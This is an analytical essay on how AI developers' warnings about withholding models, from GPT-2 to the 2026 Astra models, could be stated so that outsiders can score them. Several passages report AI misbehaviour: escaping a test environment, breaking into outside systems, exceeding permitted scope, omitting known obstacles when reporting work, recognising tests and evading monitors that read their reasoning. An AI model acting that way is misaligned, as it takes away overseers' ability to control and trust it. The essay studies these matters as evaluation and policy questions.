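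Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than issuing fewer warnings. Among students who received only advice, raising the threshold for a warning from 20% to 30% reduced the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $1,033. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability reduced it to $991. Students who saw the probabilities also trusted the forecasts more.

#### What this means for developers

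A false alarm about an AI model reduces the benefit of later warnings only where those warnings depend on other people's cooperation. A developer can keep a model on its own computers even if nobody believes its warnings. But after a false alarm, software companies may put off repairs, or the next developer with doubts may find it harder to persuade its colleagues and investors to wait, as Brundage feared.

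Suppose the next warning would save an average of 20 units if everyone heeded it, and a false alarm now makes people 10% less likely to do so. Each false alarm then loses another 2 units on top of the 1 unit lost to delay, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2% to about 6%. The loss of trust is a good reason to be more selective about warnings, but on these figures a developer should still accept that about 94% of the delays it orders at the threshold will prove unnecessary.

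How much trust a developer loses also depends on how it explains itself. In a University College London briefing, *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) reports that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are more of a problem. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% as a warning without good cause. OpenAI's defenders and critics disagree in much the same way about whether its warning over GPT-2 was justified.

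A developer that withholds a model because of a 2% risk can make the first reading more likely by publishing that estimate. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers still call the boy an alarmist when no wolf appears, so stating a probability won't satisfy everyone. But the students who salted the roads made better decisions when they could see the odds. And a developer that waited until it was 30% sure of harm would have to release many models that it should withhold under the cost-loss rule.

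## Is the defence of caution unfalsifiable?

Under the cost-loss rule, a developer can be right to withhold a model even if 98 of every 100 such delays prove unnecessary. A critic can fairly ask what evidence could show that a given delay was a mistake. If people use the model to do harm after its release, the developer was right to worry. If they don't, the developer's defenders can say that the precaution worked, that the risk was real but the harm happened not to occur this time, or that the harm is still to come. No observation seems to count against this defence, which would make it unfalsifiable.

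Any of these explanations may be true. Critics are suspicious because a defender can pick one after seeing what happened.

### The charge against predictions of doom

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though not about withheld models. They criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by methods like today's will develop alien goals and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone in pursuing them.

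Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about weaker systems that people can already observe, rather than for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because its developer trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anybody's behaviour could be explained away like this. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

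They complain both that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's AI and that today's AI contradicts it, because millions of people use these systems daily and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. (They wrote this in November 2025. Anthropic has since disclosed that its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, though that is a long way from a plot against humanity.) Today's AI can't contradict a theory that predicts nothing about it, so the complaints make sense together only if Yudkowsky and Soares have two versions of the theory, a natural one that predicts hostile behaviour now and a narrower one they fall back on when the behaviour doesn't appear.

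In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. defends the narrower version, arguing that no known model could survive without people or seize power, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. That is a good reason to expect weak systems to behave well whether or not the theory is true. But S.K. has to say how capable a model must be before its good behaviour counts as evidence against the theory.

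In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one commenter objected that people can reason logically about systems that don't exist yet. This is right, so a critic can attack a theory about such systems by finding a bad step in its reasoning, even when there is nothing to observe. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the same forum, accepts much of the charge of unfalsifiability but grants that sceptics have a similar problem, because they disagree among themselves about why AI won't cause a catastrophe.

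The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker against OpenAI and Anthropic, because they warned about models that already existed. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could build working exploits, which the British government's testers could have disproved. The charge could still apply to the forecast of harm and the claim that withholding the model was the right response.

### Telling an explanation from an excuse

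Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that statements of probability can't be strictly falsified, because no finite series of results logically contradicts them. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Scientists reject probability statements anyway, so Popper proposed a methodological rule that they should treat a hypothesis as refuted in practice when they can repeatedly produce results that it makes extremely improbable.

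One quiet release is consistent with a warning of a 20% chance of harm. But if developers gave that warning about 30 separate models and none did harm, most people would reject the 20% estimate. If it were right, the chance of such a run would be 0.8 to the power of 30, or about 1 in 800. The run would be unremarkable if the developers had warned of a 5% chance, because it would then happen about 21% of the time.

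Popper had in mind long series of similar events. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. Nobody can do the same for an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Warnings about individual models are easier to check, since there may eventually be dozens of them, but only if developers attach probabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do.

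Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, thought that scientists were often right to adjust a theory after a failed prediction instead of dropping it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune. Lakatos called this kind of revision progressive because it predicts something new, and called a revision degenerating if it only protects the theory from the latest failure.

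Defenders of caution can make each of their explanations progressive by accepting what follows from it.

| Explanation of a quiet release | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The precaution worked | More harm where people lacked the precaution | Equally little harm there |
| The risk was real but did not come about | Harm after a matching share of similar warnings | A long run of such warnings without harm |
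| The harm is still to come | Harm by some date, or once models reach some level of ability | The date or level passes quietly |

The first explanation already looks weak for GPT-2, because no notable harm followed when others released an unprotected copy. It is still open for Mythos, since the open-weight rivals are recent. Jack Clark's view that one can be right about what is coming and wrong about the timing belongs in the last row. It is a reasonable defence if it comes with a rough date, but without one anybody could repeat it every year. Anthropic's forecast that similar abilities would soon spread was a real prediction, and it came true within weeks with GPT-5.5.

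Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating theory, because some recover. He did expect its supporters to keep an honest public score.

### Is "it was only hype" any easier to refute?

A critic who calls a warning hype can explain every outcome too. The critic can say that the danger was imaginary if no harm follows the release, or that some other model would have caused the harm anyway if it does. The critic can also accuse the company of creating mystique when it withholds the model, and of never having believed the warning when it sells it.

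Critics of Mythos Preview have also given explanations that are hard to reconcile. According to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the announcement "BS from self-delusion", while the investor David Sacks said Anthropic had a history of "scare tactics". A company that has deluded itself believes its own warning, which is a different fault from frightening people for profit.

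The charge of hype can be tested once a critic says what was exaggerated. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thought early independent tests made Mythos look like a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. That was a claim about capability, and the British government's tests and Epoch AI's review are both evidence against it.

Claims about motive are harder to test. Planet Earth and Beyond pointed out that the announcement followed weeks of bad publicity. Customers had complained that Anthropic's coding assistant was getting worse, its source code had leaked, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public by the end of the year. The piece conceded that the timing proves nothing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credited the company with "some admirable restraint", but he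 also quoted a friend who thought outsiders could not separate real concern from marketing. If the friend was right, outsiders can't show that the warning was marketing either.

Defenders often reply that withholding a model costs money. An opinion piece in Mint argued that Anthropic would have released Mythos widely if it had mainly wanted publicity, and that giving up revenue suggests conviction. It added that Anthropic had reported the model's escape from a closed test environment, which a company mainly trying to sell a product would normally hide. The podcast host Rob Wiblin estimated that the model would probably push Anthropic's annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, which quotes him, objects that he didn't explain the figure and that Anthropic may have been building anticipation for a model that wasn't ready to sell.

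Outsiders can't estimate these sums well. At $200 billion a year, near the bottom of Wiblin's range, a nine-week delay would have postponed about $35 billion in sales. But a company gives up little by withholding a model it doesn't have the computing power to run for everyone. Planet Earth and Beyond mentions a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, described Anthropic as short of computing power. Mint reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. If the publicity added even 1% to that valuation, it was worth $9 billion to shareholders.

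The lost revenue is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but strong evidence only if the company could have sold the model in April. Internal documents about whether Mythos Preview was ready for sale would be more useful for judging Anthropic's sincerity than another uneventful year. Mint's writer thought that Anthropic's chief executive probably believed the warning and that the company benefited from it anyway, which seems the most likely explanation. Even if the motive was purely commercial, the decision could still have been sound.

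### The swine flu programme of 1976

Later events can count against the claim that a model is dangerous. The claim that withholding it was reasonable needs a different test, because it depends on how people used the evidence they had at the time. Anyone who defends the decision on those grounds must accept that an investigation of how it was made may go against them, as one did after an American vaccination programme.

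In February 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. It was related to the virus that scientists blamed for the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 450,000 Americans. One soldier died, thirteen fell ill, and up to 500 others seemed to have caught the virus and resisted it. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country by December. More than 40 million people had the injection, but the pandemic never came. In December officials suspended the programme because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them.

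The next health secretary asked two Harvard professors to review what had happened. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), listed seven faults in how officials had made the decision, none of which was predicting a pandemic that didn't arrive. For example, the officials had been overconfident in theories with little evidence, had committed themselves to deciding more than they had to, and had not dealt with uncertainty in a way that prepared them to reconsider.

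Several of them were already present on 10 March, when expert advisers met at the federal Center for Disease Control. Most of the advisers seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not argue about these figures. Russell Alexander of the University of Washington asked at what point in the progress of the disease and the preparations the government should store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. A *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered that Alexander asked this seriously and got no answer.

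David Sencer, the centre's director, then wrote a memorandum in which he called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, due within two weeks. Only the decision to make the vaccine was that urgent, because manufacturers had to buy the eggs in which they grew it.

In *Reflections*, the review's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg describe how Reuel Stallones, another adviser, explained the committee's logic to them. He drew a table of four cases, in which avoidable harm occurred only if there was a pandemic and no programme. The table leaves out any harm the programme might do, so someone who reasons like this will want the programme however unlikely the pandemic is. Here the critics' charge is correct, because the only evidence about the disease that could have changed the answer was proof that it had gone. President Ford had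 the same difficulty that summer. He had no grounds for changing course as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown.

Sencer's staff had a serious argument against storing the vaccine. An injection took two weeks to give immunity, while infection made people ill within days, and air travel could spread the virus before clinics were ready. Neustadt and Fineberg complain that Sencer, who chaired the meeting, never let the advisers debate this fully. They suggest he could have ordered the vaccine at once and made the injections depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also thought that a smaller first response would have served the country well even if the virus had returned.

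If that is right, their criticism doesn't depend on the outcome. But they admit to having had the benefit of hindsight, and they relied heavily on interviews held after the event. Probably nobody would have commissioned a search for mistakes if the vaccine had stopped a deadly epidemic. The best answer to these doubts is that some of the evidence dates from March 1976. According to the minutes, the committee agreed that production must proceed and that officials should plan how to give the vaccine, and Neustadt and Fineberg found that its members had got no further than that.

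The comparison with AI is useful only if it matches the right steps. Publishing a model's weights is like injecting a vaccine, because neither can be undone, while keeping a finished model in-house is more like keeping the vaccine in a refrigerator. The review therefore supports delaying an irreversible step and asking Alexander's question on the day the delay begins.

### What would count against withholding a model

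A similar review could find an AI developer at fault regardless of how its model behaved after release. For example, the developer's threat model, its account of how someone could use the model to do harm, might leave out a step. A propagandist using GPT-2 had to want machine-written text, get the program to produce something usable, get it to readers and persuade them. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement was mostly about the quality of the text.

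The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained about this the same month. It said OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing access to academics. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with security researchers who delay publishing a flaw, because no software maker could fix the public's exposure to fake news and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. The EFF took no position on whether withholding the model was correct, and the quiet release nine months later couldn't have influenced its complaint. OpenAI later gave researchers access and published their findings, which answered part of the complaint.

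A developer would also be at fault for withholding a model that added no marginal risk, if it could have known this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to check. Analysts first name the threat, then describe the harm people could already do and the existing defences, and then give evidence of what the new model adds. The paper is about models with open weights, but the same comparison works for a withheld one.

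The day after the announcement, Marcus raised the question of marginal risk in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He said that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least on a simplified task. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made the more specific criticism that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often its findings were false alarms. She added that Anthropic had made its claims harder for experts to check by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation. Her comments are reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*.

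Khlaaf was right about the gaps. Anthropic gave the example of an FFmpeg flaw that automated tools had missed, but one example can't replace a systematic comparison. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, adds that the cybersecurity section of Anthropic's 244-page report on the model gives no count of previously unknown flaws and no false-alarm rate. Anthropic later supplied some of the missing figures, which are quoted by Davi Ottenheimer, a hostile critic. Mythos had reported 23,019 findings, people had checked 1,752 of them, and 90.6% of those were genuine. If the checked findings were typical, about one in ten was a false alarm. Anthropic should have had a false-alarm rate ready in April, but this rate doesn't weaken its case.

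The British government's institute tested Mythos and published results that same month, which weakens Khlaaf's point about independent checks. But the institute could do this only because Anthropic gave it access that other researchers did not have.

A developer would also be at fault if it left unanswered a well-informed objection that could have changed its decision, as Alexander's was. Dissent alone proves little, because experts nearly always disagree. Shevlane's interviews include a possible case at OpenAI, where a colleague warned in April 2019 that the policy team lacked the research to decide about the larger versions of GPT-2. OpenAI was by then arranging for outside partners to study them, so this objection had more effect than Alexander's. Nobody has published a comparable account of the discussions inside Anthropic.

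The best case against OpenAI may be that it didn't run a small test first. It could have asked a few programmers to spend two weeks in January 2019 trying to produce convincing phishing messages with the full model. By November it knew that this was hard to do without a person checking the output. Suppose that running such a trial loses 0.1 units of value, and that it has a 50% chance of showing that a delay that would lose 2 units is unnecessary. Skipping the trial then loses a net 0.9 units on average. OpenAI could have seen this without hindsight. But the mistake was modest, because the public lost little while GPT-2 was withheld, and OpenAI used the delay for fuller tests of the same kind. Anthropic had tested its model far more before it announced anything. The main gap in its testing was evidence about well-defended targets, which would have taken a lot of time and resources to get.

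Neither company fully answered Alexander's question. OpenAI didn't say what would change its mind, and Anthropic, which was waiting for better safeguards, didn't say how well they would have to work.

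## What must a warning state so that it can be scored?

Nobody can grade the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview as forecasts, because neither developer said how likely harm was or when to expect it. A warning that people can grade afterwards has eight parts:

1. The model and the form of release. Open weights, hosted access and access for selected users carry different risks, and the model a developer eventually sells may not be the one it warned about.
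2. The harmful event, with a threshold. A forecast of "more cyberattacks" will come true in almost any year. A forecast that attacks will force at least ten hospitals to cancel operations can fail.
3. The route to harm. Other people can then look for a step that wouldn't work, or try to block one. If harm comes by a route the developer never considered, they can also tell that it was partly lucky.
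4. The comparison with existing tools. Harm that attackers could have done just as easily without the model isn't part of its marginal risk.
5. The period. Without a deadline, a defender can say every year that the harm is still to come.
6. The probability. A quiet release is strong evidence against a 90% chance of visible harm and very weak evidence against a 5% chance.
7. How anyone would detect the harm, and who decides whether it has happened. A developer that decides this itself is marking its own work.
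8. What would lead the developer to withdraw the warning before the deadline. This lets a delay end early, and it shows that the warning depends on evidence.

Few developers could supply all this at once. A developer that discovers a serious danger shouldn't wait to appoint judges before warning people, and a detailed account of how the harm could happen could help an attacker cause it. But the developer could publish a rough warning immediately, add most of the rest within weeks and keep the sensitive details sealed.

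### The GPT-2 warning, rewritten

In February 2019 OpenAI said only that it could imagine uses such as spam and fake news. The table shows what a warning that could be scored might have looked like. All its numbers, judges and tests are invented.

| Part | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- |
| Model and release | The full GPT-2, with open weights |
| Harmful event | Someone posts at least 100,000 items written by GPT-2 or a copy of it, and passes them off as the work of people |
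| Route | A programmer trains the model further on reviews or news and posts its output without checking each item |
| Existing tools | The campaign would have cost at least ten times as much with paid writers or with earlier text generators |
| Period | Until 14 February 2021 |
| Probability | 10% if OpenAI publishes the model now, 8% if it waits nine months, 5% if it never publishes |
| Detection and judges | Three named outside researchers decide, using websites' reports and published investigations; they expect to notice half of all such campaigns |
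| Withdrawal | Five programmers fail, after two weeks with the full model, to produce convincing phishing messages without editing them |

The judges should adjust the forecast for the share of such campaigns they expect to miss. If they expect to notice only half, a 10% risk of a campaign means a 5% chance of a confirmed one, so they should grade the forecast as if it had been 5%.

OpenAI published the full model after nine months, and no campaign of this size is known to have followed. Of the three forecasts, only the 8% one was therefore tested, and a single release without a known campaign is very weak evidence against it. The condition for withdrawal might have mattered more. A trial in March could have shown what OpenAI knew by November about the model's unreliability, which could have ended the delay months earlier.

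### Grading a forecast

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who gave it 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

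Suppose one of ten releases leads to visible harm. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of harm every time has a Brier score of 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the nine quiet releases and 0.9², or 0.81, for the harmful one, which gives a mean of 0.09. A forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0 for each quiet release and 1 for the harmful one, which gives a mean of 0.10.

| Forecast of harm | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic penalty |
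| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% for every release | 0.100 | Infinite |
| 1% for every release | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 10% for every release | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 50% for every release | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 50% for the harmful release, 5% for the others | 0.027 | 0.12 |

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

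q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the forecaster states, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q.

Many natural scoring methods lack this property. If judges used the plain difference instead of its square, the forecaster who always said 10% would average 0.18 and the one who always said 0% would average 0.10. Anyone who thought harm was less likely than not would get a better expected score by saying it was impossible. People make a similar mistake when they praise a critic for being right about nine releases out of ten.

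### Forecasters who always say no

In Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the rock with "it's the wind" painted on it is in effect a forecaster who always says 0%. Under the logarithmic score, a single harmful release gives such a forecaster an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. That penalty is fair for calling something impossible, but few critics who dismiss a warning as hype mean that literally. If asked for a number, many would probably say something like 1%, and they would then score modestly worse than the 10% forecaster. A fair comparison therefore requires probabilities from critics too.

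However, someone who says 10% every time gives a better number than the rock but is no better at telling a dangerous model from a harmless one. The forecaster in the table's last row can tell them apart, and has by far the best scores. Developers that warn about only some of their models are claiming this skill, so judges should also grade their forecasts for the models they released without a warning.

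A short record is also a poor guide to which forecaster is right. If each release has a 10% chance of leading to harm, there is a 35% chance that ten in a row will be quiet, which would give a perfect record to someone who always said 0%. The 10% forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per release. It would take about 140 independent releases for that difference to reach twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance.

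A forecaster's score also doesn't measure whether the decision to withhold was right. In the earlier example, a delay was justified if the chance of harm was above 2%. A developer that believed the 1% forecaster would therefore have released all ten models, and one that believed the 10% forecaster would have released none, even though the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by less than 0.01.

### The forecast that nobody tests

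A warning can be scored only if the developer releases the model. If a developer says that releasing a model now has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and then withholds the model, nobody finds out what an immediate release would have done. Releasing the model six months later with new safeguards tests a different forecast.

Withholding a model leaves the forecast of its harm untested, and the untested forecasts are the ones in dispute. Suppose a developer gives 90 models a 1% chance of causing harm and another ten a 20% chance, then releases only the 90. Years later, outsiders can check whether about one of the 90 led to harm, but they can't tell whether the 20% should have been 2% or 60%. They learn less about the developer's most alarming forecasts the more consistently it withholds the models it considers risky.

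The usual incentive to be honest also disappears. An employee who believes the risk is 20% but badly wants the company to wait can say 60%. If this persuades colleagues to withhold the model, nobody ever scores the forecast.

A developer could restore the test with a lottery, by releasing a few randomly chosen models that it would otherwise withhold and comparing the results with its forecasts. But no responsible developer would publish the weights of a model that it thought had a 20% chance of causing a disaster just to test its forecasts. A lottery is acceptable only where the choice is close, for example between a delay of six weeks and one of ten, so it provides evidence only about close cases.

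### What can be tested anyway

Developers can recover part of the lost evidence by forecasting the risk of each option they considered. A developer might estimate a 20% chance of serious harm with open weights, 5% with hosted access and safeguards, 3% with access for selected users and 2% with no release. If it chooses hosted access, events will test only the 5% estimate, and being right about that option doesn't prove it right about the others. But critics can see how much the developer thinks each precaution reduces the risk. In this example, it thinks hosted access with safeguards removes 15 percentage points of risk compared with open weights. Limiting access to selected users would remove only 2 more, so the developer would need a special reason to impose that limit.

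The forecast of harm if the model is withheld should rarely be zero. Rivals may catch up, thieves may steal the weights, and the model may do harm while the developer is still testing it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Outsiders can test claims about capability without a release, but such a test can refute a warning much more easily than it can prove one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model can build serious attacks unaided, a 30% chance that criminals would then get hold of it and try, and a 20% chance that they would do enough damage to reach the threshold. Multiplying these gives a 5.4% chance of harm by this route. If independent testers confirm the ability, the estimate rises only to 6%, because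 it is still uncertain whether criminals would get the model, use it and do enough damage. If the testers find that the model lacks the ability, the estimate falls almost to zero.

Forecasting smaller events that should precede the large one also helps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the company's safety rules, argues that when a developer hosts a model, small-scale misuse will probably occur and be noticed before large-scale misuse occurs. A developer could predict how many serious attempts its monitors will catch in the first three months. This would produce many more forecasts to grade than waiting for a disaster. But blocked attempts show that people want to do harm, not that they would have succeeded, and a single well-prepared attack may come without smaller ones first.

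If a forecast contains details too dangerous to publish, a developer can seal it by publishing a hash, as Anthropic did with its files on software flaws, and reveal the text on a date fixed in advance. A company could still seal one forecast of disaster and another of calm, then reveal only the one that came true. An outside body should record how many forecasts the company seals and check that it reveals them all. Sealing prevents people from rewriting a forecast afterwards, but it does not test what would have happened if the developer had released the model.

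### Three warnings from 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI warned about the hacking ability of its model GPT-6 Astra, then released it with restrictions. In late September it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely.

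| Part | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff fears in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and release | Named; hosted, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted | Named; planned release | Unnamed models; public release |
| Harmful event | Published definitions of the dangerous ability and of severe harm | Two faults, with no threshold | Loss of control, with no threshold |
| Route | Attackers use the model, or it acts without permission | Implied: it exceeds its permission | Models cheat in training and deceive their monitors |
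| Existing tools | Test results compared with OpenAI's previous model | None reported | "Far more powerful" than released models |
| Period | None | None reported | None |
| Probability | None | None reported | None |
| Detection and judges | Monitoring described; OpenAI decides | OpenAI decides | None |
| Withdrawal | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | None reported | None agreed |

None of the three warnings included a probability or a deadline, so nobody can give them a Brier score. They differ greatly in how much else outsiders can check.

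### GPT-6 Astra and the published threshold

The warning about Astra is the most complete, because OpenAI had defined the danger more than a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes what a model must be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened [specially protected] real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

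On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. This would be accurate whether the chance was 2% or 80%, so it commits the company to very little. But whether Astra had reached that level was a question about its capability, which OpenAI could answer without releasing the model. *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, reports that it had.

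Outsiders can check some of the evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer when a hardened browser on it opened a single file, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. In another test, on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting these two to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real.

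It is harder to check whether this amounts to "many" hardened systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. But the attacks OpenAI described in its post were on one browser and one operating system. In November it also rated a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical, yet Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. The rating is compatible with these results if a system can be hardened without being fully protected. But fair-minded judges could read the threshold differently, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model meets it. An internal group makes a recommendation,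 the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

A threshold also has to stay fixed while people use it. On 18 August, between the two statements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Both statements repeat the April 2025 definition almost word for word, so the company doesn't seem to have changed the test to suit the result.

OpenAI was less clear about what would follow from the result. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. By 1 September it had paused some of Astra's training, resumed it under stricter controls and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It explained what the safeguards had to prevent but not how reliably they had to prevent it. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get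 round its rules, compared with 59% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, and there are other safeguards besides refusals, but without a target nobody can say whether 91.5% was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had similarly complained that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse of High models.

OpenAI's comparison with existing tools is also incomplete. OpenAI tracks only "net new" dangers, meaning that people couldn't have done the same harm with the tools of about 2021 and no access to advanced AI. The decision to withhold Astra should depend on how much it added to what people could already do with Mythos 5 or GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The 2021 baseline doesn't show that, though it is reasonable for measuring how much AI in general has added to the danger. OpenAI does consider rivals' models when it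 decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, but its September post compares Astra's abilities only with those of its own previous model.

OpenAI's framework has an admirably concrete definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold is so high that the October attacks on PHP probably wouldn't meet it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because its risks didn't fit the criteria, and most of the harms the company feared from GPT-2 would no longer count as severe.

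As with Mythos, a quiet year with Astra would be weak evidence about the original alarm, because the public got a restricted version. It would be better evidence for OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient, but still not strong evidence, because harm on that scale would be rare even with poor safeguards. A disaster that investigators traced to Astra would be strong evidence against that claim.

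OpenAI has since suggested that the whole industry should share such thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should pass each one only after demonstrating that their safeguards are good enough, and that they should measure progress partly by perplexity, the measure in the 2019 joke about GPT-2 ("So it's dangerous now"). A shared measure would make it harder for a company to choose a favorable test. But the joke still has a point, because perplexity measures general ability, so someone would still have to forecast what harm a model with a given perplexity might do. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgment.

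### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said less about GPT-6.1. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that the company's researchers raised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

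Researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but said some information was missing. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He took these terms to mean that a model should respect limits on what it may do, even when breaking them would help it finish a task. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

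Baronchelli still thought OpenAI was plainly right. He argued that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a good argument for withholding the model. But carmakers have to meet published braking standards, which let an outsider test whether a car passes, and OpenAI published no such standard for GPT-6.1.

It could have, because this fault is easier to measure than the chance that criminals will misuse a model. A developer can give the model thousands of realistic tasks and count how often it does something it has no permission to do. If the standard were fewer than one serious breach in 10,000 tasks, then by the rule of three, about 30,000 tasks without a breach would support the claim at the 95% level. Failing the test would settle the matter, but passing would not, because, as Barez warned, tests can't reveal everything a model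 might do in a new situation.

The lack of a standard became a problem on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have cared mainly about the other fault, but outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

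The report's findings also make good test results harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A warning that relies on such monitors to detect harm should therefore estimate how often they would miss it.

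### The staff who fear their own models

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. One headline on the report was "models too powerful to ever release". As with GPT-2, the headline made a stronger claim than the article. Some insiders in the article thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

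The report has enough sources to be good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it is much weaker as a forecast. The sources don't identify a model, a harmful event or a date, and they disagree about what should happen next, so almost any outcome would prove some of them right. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources' colleagues think the models are safe. The sources are also anonymous, which is understandable for people criticising their employers, but it means nobody can track which of them judged well.

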